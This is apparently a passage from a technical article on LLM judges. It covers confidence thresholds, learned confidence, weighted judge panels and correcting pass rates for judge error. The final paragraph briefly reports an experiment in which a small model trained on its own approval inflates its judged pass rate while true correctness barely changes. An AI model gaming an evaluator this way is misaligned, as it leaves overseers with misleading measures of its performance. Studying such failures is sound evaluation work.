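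The guarantee still holds if the researcher fixes the list of thresholds in advance. The search can end at a threshold where the true disagreement rate is too high only if it first gets past the highest such threshold on the list, and the bound limits the probability of that to at most δ. An uneven curve mainly reduces coverage, because the search may stop early and reject many verdicts it could safely have accepted.

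Jin and colleagues try to fix this by learning a better ranking. They run the judge with many different subsets of the simulated annotators' examples and feed all the resulting probabilities to a small neural network. They train the network to give verdicts that agree with people a higher confidence than verdicts that don't, by at least a margin that training also adjusts. Since the network uses many probabilities instead of one, it can change the order of the verdicts, which an increasing map can't do. For Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval, AUROC rose from .62 with simulated annotators to .70. The method takes a lot of computation because, as they define it, the judge must run once for each subset, and five annotators with five examples each give 155 subsets.

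They then used the new confidence in the threshold method, with a target of 85% agreement and a δ of .10. The target should therefore hold in at least 90% of runs. They tried two cascades of three judges on four datasets. The first cascade starts with Llama 3 8B and the second with Mistral-7B:

| Dataset | First cascade, simulated annotators | First cascade, learned | Second cascade, simulated annotators | Second cascade, learned |
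|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| Summaries | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The learned confidence did better in every setting, but it reached 90% in only two of the eight. Part of the shortfall may be chance, because a run counted as a success only if the observed agreement in its test set reached 85%, and agreement in a finite test set can fall below that even when the true rate doesn't. But chance can't explain why, with token probabilities, both cascades missed the target in all 1,000 runs on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Random splits of one dataset should satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the cause of that failure is unclear. A developer who wants to rely on such a guarantee should test it on fresh labels first.

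### Panels of judges

A panel can turn several judges' votes into one probability. If judges err independently and the two answers are equally likely to be right beforehand, a judge with accuracy a should have a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)), and the weighted votes add up to the logit of that probability. A judge that is right 70% of the time has a weight of .85. A judge that is right 30% of the time is just as informative, but its weight is −.85 because its votes need to be reversed.

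Li (2026) argues against dropping weak judges in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. If one knew exactly how reliable every combination of votes was, adding a judge could never make the best possible log loss worse. In practice, one has to estimate that reliability from limited labels, and judges often make the same mistakes. If three independent judges, each 70% accurate, choose the same answer, they justify 93% confidence. If the three are near copies of each other, the justified confidence is closer to 70%.

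Li tested panels on four benchmarks. For JudgeBench, the panel had 38 judges, and half of the 350 pairs served for fitting and half for testing. The table shows the results before and after beta calibration:

| Panel | Accuracy before | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all 38 | 70.4% | .568 | .023 |
| All 38, weighted | 73.9% | 1.224 | .016 |
| Five most accurate, weighted | 79.3% | .589 | .019 |

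The weighted panel's log loss before calibration is much worse than the .693 from always reporting 50%, presumably because the panel adds up 38 overlapping votes as if they were independent. After calibration, the full panel beats the five best judges.

A log loss of .016 is suspiciously low. A wrong verdict has a loss of at least .693, the loss for a probability of 50%, so at most 2.3% of the calibrated verdicts can be wrong, compared with 26% before calibration. An increasing map can change verdicts only by moving the cutoff between the two labels, which corrects errors on one label and can add errors on the other. If the fitted map was increasing, nearly all of the original errors must have been on pairs with the same label. That would be strange if the correct answer came first about as often as second.

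The most likely explanation is that almost all the labels were the same, for example because the data listed the correct answer first in every pair. A map could then assign about 98% to the first answer every time, whatever the judges chose, and get a log loss of .016. With evenly balanced labels, no constant forecast can do better than .693. The simple majority's result also fits this explanation, since its log loss drops to .023 although it was right on only 70% of the pairs. Li does not report this explanation, which is inferred from the published scores. Counting the labels would show whether it is right.

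Until then, the result isn't good evidence that a calibrated panel can identify the correct answer on JudgeBench almost every time. The comparison between the full panel and the five best judges is also in doubt, because it may only show how quickly each fitted map stopped depending on the votes. The theoretical case for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these figures, but it assumes enough labels to learn how the judges' errors overlap. Judges also share confident errors, which reduces the gain from a larger panel.

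### Correcting a pass rate

Often a developer only needs to know what share of a model's answers are correct, not which verdicts are right. The share that a judge passes is a biased estimate of this, but the developer can correct it without any confidence figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a formula from 1978 that also corrects estimates from imperfect medical tests.

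Let q1 be the share of correct answers that the judge passes and q0 the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the expected pass rate p is

p = θ · q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 60% of the answers, and that it passes 90% of correct answers (q1 = .90) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q0 = .70). The corrected rate is (.60 + .70 − 1) / (.70 + .90 − 1) = .30 / .60 = .50. To check this, take 1,000 answers of which 500 are correct. The judge passes 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the incorrect ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

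The bias depends on the true rate. With these values of q1 and q0, the pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct and too low when more than 75% are. The bias also makes models look more alike. If one model is right 50% of the time and another 60%, their expected pass rates are 60% and 66%, so a real difference of 10 points looks like 6.

Developers have to estimate q1 and q0 from answers that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. For a large number of answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

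[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² · q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²,

where n is the number of answers judged, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of labelled answers that are incorrect and correct. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the example has a 95% margin of about .10. The raw pass rate would have a margin of only .03, but around the wrong value. Judging more answers helps little after that, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few answers of each kind first, then spending the remaining effort on the kind that contributes more uncertainty.

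The formula fails when q0 + q1 = 1 because its denominator is zero. The judge then passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so the pass rate contains no information about θ. If the sum is below 1, the judge passes incorrect answers more often than correct ones. Lee and colleagues assume that the sum is above 1.

When q0 + q1 is only slightly above 1, small errors in the estimates have large effects. For the generous judge of programming feedback in an earlier example, q1 was .96 and q0 was .25, a sum of 1.21. If it passes 93.9% of a set, the corrected rate is 90%. If q0 were .15 instead, the corrected rate would be 81%, and if q0 were .35, it would be 93%. The formula can also return impossible values. In the first example, a pass rate of 25% would give −8%, since a judge that wrongly passes 30% of incorrect answers should pass at least 30% of any set. Lee and colleagues set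 such values to 0 or 1, but a result far outside that range suggests that the estimates of q0 and q1 don't fit the answers being judged.

The correction also requires the judge's error rates to be the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones. The share of correct answers can change without making the correction inaccurate, because the formula uses separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers. But if incorrect answers become more or less convincing, the judge's error rate on them changes and the correction becomes inaccurate. In Zhou's experiment, where a small model was trained on its own approval of its answers, the formula corrects the pass rate before training from 72% to 23%, close to the true rate of about 20%. With the same error rates, the formula would give 94% after training, although the true rate had hardly changed.
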